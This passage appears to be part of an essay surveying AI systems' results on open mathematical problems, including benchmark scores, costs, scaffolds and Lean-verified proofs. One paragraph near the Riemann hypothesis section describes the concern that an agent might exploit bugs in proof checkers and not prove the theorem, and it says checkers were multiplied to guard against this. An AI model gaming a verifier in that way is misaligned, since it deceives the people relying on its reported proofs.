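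Each model had one run per conjecture, with a spending limit of $50, standard mathematical software and no internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that had tried the same conjectures earlier, resolved 44 (9%) at a similar cost per success.

AlphaProof Nexus runs a much more complex search. It keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some steps left blank. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro try to improve a sketch, and they can send a blank step to AlphaProof. Other models rank the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the program is more likely to build on the higher-ranked ones. The search ends when a sketch has no blanks left and passes a final check.

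Adamczewski's agent was just a model with a few tools in a loop, but it resolved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus. Giving it a library of 476,000 papers or a more sophisticated agent loop made no difference. However, the agent used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were two to three months newer than the main model in AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

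A single run also allows more than the one attempt Claude Opus 5 had at the IMO, because the model can submit a proof to Lean, read the errors and try again until it reaches the spending limit. Solve rates rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. We would expect this if pass rates on different conjectures were spread over many orders of magnitude, so that each tenfold increase brought a similar number of new conjectures within reach. Claude Fable 5 did best on a random subset of 100 conjectures, solving 44% with a limit of $200 per conjecture. If the trend continued, reaching 64% would require a limit of about $20,000 per conjecture.

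Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% involve sequences whose entries list no links or references. The selection process also deliberately excluded famous problems. These results are strong evidence that models can prove things nobody had proved, but they do little to show that a competent specialist couldn't have done the same in a few weeks.

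Models succeed much less often on problems that people have tried hard to solve. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 of the most interesting and apparently difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Five models each had one run per problem, with a limit of $300. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks the background theory.

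OpenAI has tried the largest list of open problems, giving its model about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In October 2026 it published 372 results. OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions, which would be about 6% of the problems tried. Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Within days of publication, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

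| Problems | System | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 9% |
| About 4,000 problems posed by OpenAI | An OpenAI model | 9%, including partial solutions |
| 353 statements of Erdős problems and variants | AlphaProof Nexus | 3% |
| 68 prominent Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra | 3% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the models, budgets and standards differ. Even a 3% rate on Bloom's 68 problems means solving two of them, which most mathematicians would be very pleased to do in a career.

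### One long attempt or several shorter ones

A lab with a fixed budget for an open problem can use it for several attempts or one longer attempt. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Its program, also called h1, has a model edit a Lean file, read the errors and submit the result. If the checker rejects it, the program summarises what the model has proved and which approaches have failed, and the model continues from there.

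The comparison used five Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main model in every case. AlphaProof Nexus also has a basic agent, a simple loop like h1.

| Method | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent, three attempts | 75% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full system | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

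These costs exclude failed searches. When Moalla and colleagues included them, one long h1 attempt reached an 82.5% success rate for an average of $138, while three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. With larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single one.

In a long attempt, the model keeps the lemmas it has proved but may never give up on a bad approach. Moalla and colleagues conclude that the best balance depends on the problem and the budget and is hard to set in advance.

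The success rates are high because the table covers only problems that all three systems had solved at least once. The full AlphaProof Nexus also solved a sixth problem, but all sixteen h1 attempts at it ended with Lean running out of time. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled eight of 236 open statements, or about 3%. One was an OEIS conjecture that a certain sequence satisfies a(n) = 4a(n−1) − a(n−3) + a(n−4) from n = 4 onwards.

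In the team's experiments, a single successful attempt took up to 95 hours and as many as 1,123 rounds of summarising and continuing. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. Among other things, the detailed prompts told the model not to give up just because a problem was open.

The system also "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. The Lean version of the conjecture lacked an assumption, so Lean correctly accepted a proof about the wrong statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the library containing the faulty version, lists 291 corrections of such mistakes.

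### First Proof and scaffolds for prose

The First Proof project tests AI models on research mathematics in ordinary language. Mathematicians had solved its problems in their own research but not yet published the solutions. The problems therefore aren't strictly open, but each has a solution that no model has read.

In the second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions on ten problems without knowing who or what had written them. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five problems essentially right. IMProofBench, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven using the same model, which it let consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck. The counts are ranges because some proofs were borderline.

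A difference of about two problems in ten could be luck. Even a real difference wouldn't show whether the council helped by rejecting bad proofs or by suggesting ideas, because models from different companies may succeed on different problems, as NVIDIA's checkpoints did. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro already combines several models behind one interface, so it isn't a bare model either.

More elaborate agents made no difference on OEIS Open. One plausible explanation is that those models already got reliable feedback from Lean, whereas a model writing prose has to get feedback from other models. Nobody has tested this directly.

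Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, said that the council ran up almost $1,000 in charges on some problems and still gave a wrong answer. In another case, an AI succeeded with a strategy that the problem's authors had rejected as too tedious.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives more, but the count still grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. Erdős conjectured that this limit on growth holds for every arrangement.

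In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) pairs of points exactly distance 1 apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

This problem is one of Bloom's three exceptions, so neglect is a poor explanation for why it had stayed open. Much less is known about how the model solved it. Adamczewski counts the proof among the results for which outsiders don't know the success rate, the average cost or how far human prompts steered the search.

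### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) is undone by the map from (x, y) to (x − y², y). According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity built from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant.

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had helped find. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. One can check the counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. A Lean proof then confirmed the result against a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* library, so nobody could have adjusted the statement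 to fit the counterexample.

Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. So although fast verification makes it practical to try a vast number of candidates, the number of attempts alone is unlikely to explain the discovery.

Three polynomials of degree at most 5 in three variables have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3^168 possible maps, or about 10^80. Singling out one of them takes about 266 bits of information, while a perfect verifier that picks the only success from a trillion attempts contributes about 40. Other maps in the collection might also be counterexamples, which would reduce the number of bits needed, but a search that succeeds in any feasible number of attempts almost certainly needs proposals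 far better than random.

So even if Claude made a great many attempts, good proposals must have narrowed the search for the most part. The prompts aren't public, so it's unclear how much of those proposals came from Claude and how much from Alpöge.

### Local smoothing

According to the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, a wave can stay extremely concentrated only briefly, so at a typical moment it is far less concentrated. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the conjecture for two dimensions in 2019.

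OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October 2026 and a Lean version the next day. The result also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, two other central problems of analysis, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture only the year before.

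The key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary partial differential equation, which may be a new technique. Abreu and colleagues' account of how models surpass their sources does not include discovering new techniques, so the equation could show a way of exceeding human-written training data that their account leaves out. Experts may still find that it closely resembles something already known.

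According to 杨, after OpenAI had the proof, it brought in outside experts to discuss how to work with mathematicians on the result. There is no published count of failed attempts.

OpenAI's other results show that the amount of searching can vary widely. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results released on 6 October came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost per result at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, including them would make the cost of each of the 372 results nearly eleven times as high.

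By contrast, OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, involved about 10,000 agents exchanging messages over 88 hours, or about a century of agent time if they all ran throughout. The result settled a version of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force.

### The Riemann hypothesis

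The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the best known of these problems. It is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of exactly ½. The zeta function encodes the distribution of prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The proof also covers a family of related functions. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, explains the plan. The hard part is to show that certain sums over primes stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x over long ranges of x. A zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would eventually push the sums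 past that limit, so there can't be one. The function's symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below ½.

Nobody has read the whole proof, so confidence in it depends on how it was checked. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the exact statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Several independently written checkers accepted the finished proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

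Using several checkers mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. The community also checked this proof with a formally verified checker that Breitner had recently written.

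The proof is correct, but it doesn't show what Claude can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine's reporting, which contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single-prompt results. Alpöge had brought the work to a promising combination of ideas before Claude pulled ahead on the technical development. Counting attempts makes little sense because each exchange built on earlier ones.

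An earlier failure suggests how much the guidance mattered. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it didn't succeed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude later made progress on a related question, raising the proportion of zeros proved to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The two efforts may have used different versions of Claude, so guidance isn't the only possible reason for the later success.

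### What "superhuman" could mean

AI systems are already "superhuman" if the word means solving particular problems that the best human mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The unit distance and local smoothing results are the clearest cases, since experts had worked on both problems for decades and the reported human role in finding the proofs is small. The Riemann hypothesis is better described as an achievement of a mathematician and a model together. Even the autonomous results don't show that no human could ever have found the proofs, but we don't apply that standard when one mathematician succeeds where others have failed.

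Models may instead be doing what experts can do, only faster and across more fields. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The results from OEIS Open, where a resolved conjecture cost about $10 on average, also fit this interpretation.

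Speed and breadth can also lead to results that no individual would reach. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Very few people could hold all of that in mind. I suspect the line between having broader knowledge than any expert and being better than any expert is less clear than it sounds.

The case is weakest for a third standard, being better than people at choosing questions and building theories. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-authored, stresses that research includes developing definitions and conjectures as well as proving theorems. It adds that a machine-checked proof can't by itself show that a result is new or significant. People chose the questions in every list of problems in this section, so the models' ability to choose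 good questions is untested, rather than shown to be poor.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the Navier–Stokes problem, called OpenAI's result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take up the comparison and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been.

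Tao is more concerned with what happens to a field after AI helps solve one of its problems. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) argued that the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct practical importance, and that an AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them and placed the Riemann proof last.

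On this view, a proof that nobody understands serves only part of its purpose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand, but thought distilling its ideas would take years. This suggests that counting solved problems is a poor way to measure mathematical progress, though it doesn't cast doubt on the models' ability to find proofs.

### Did Olympiad scores foretell these results?

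OpenAI announced the first of the landmark results, the unit distance disproof, on 20 May 2026, two months before any AI system got full marks at the IMO. At the time of the announcement, the best official IMO score by an AI system was 35 points, in 2025.

Those scores didn't translate immediately into research ability. On 20 August 2025, a month after the gold-level results, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro a recent paper on optimisation and asked it to improve the main theorem. The paper had shown that a certain method behaves well for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function being minimised can bend. The same researchers had since extended this to 1.75/L, the best possible. GPT-5 Pro proved 1.5/L in under 18 minutes. Bubeck estimated that the proof would have taken some experts hours and most a few days. OpenAI's internal models, which could think for hours, found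 the optimal 1.75/L result without seeing the paper.

In the summer of 2025 there was already a sign that longer reasoning helped with research as well as contests. OpenAI's Olympiad team said that summer that nothing in its new training technique was specific to the IMO. Anyone who took the team's IMO result as evidence of a general method, rather than of skill limited to competitions, could reasonably expect further progress.

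The scores were much less useful for predicting how often a model would succeed. With the same program, h1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO at about $8 each, but only eight of the 236 open statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved all six IMO problems in h1, so their contest scores didn't distinguish them. But on 100 very advanced algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38 per problem, while Gemini solved 81 at $113.

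The gap between six out of six on Olympiad problems and eight out of 236 on research problems supports Kevin Buzzard's distinction between the two. But the gap closed on some very hard problems sooner than his scepticism suggested. By November 2026, he had written four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, and eight days later the Lean community was using them to check the Riemann hypothesis.
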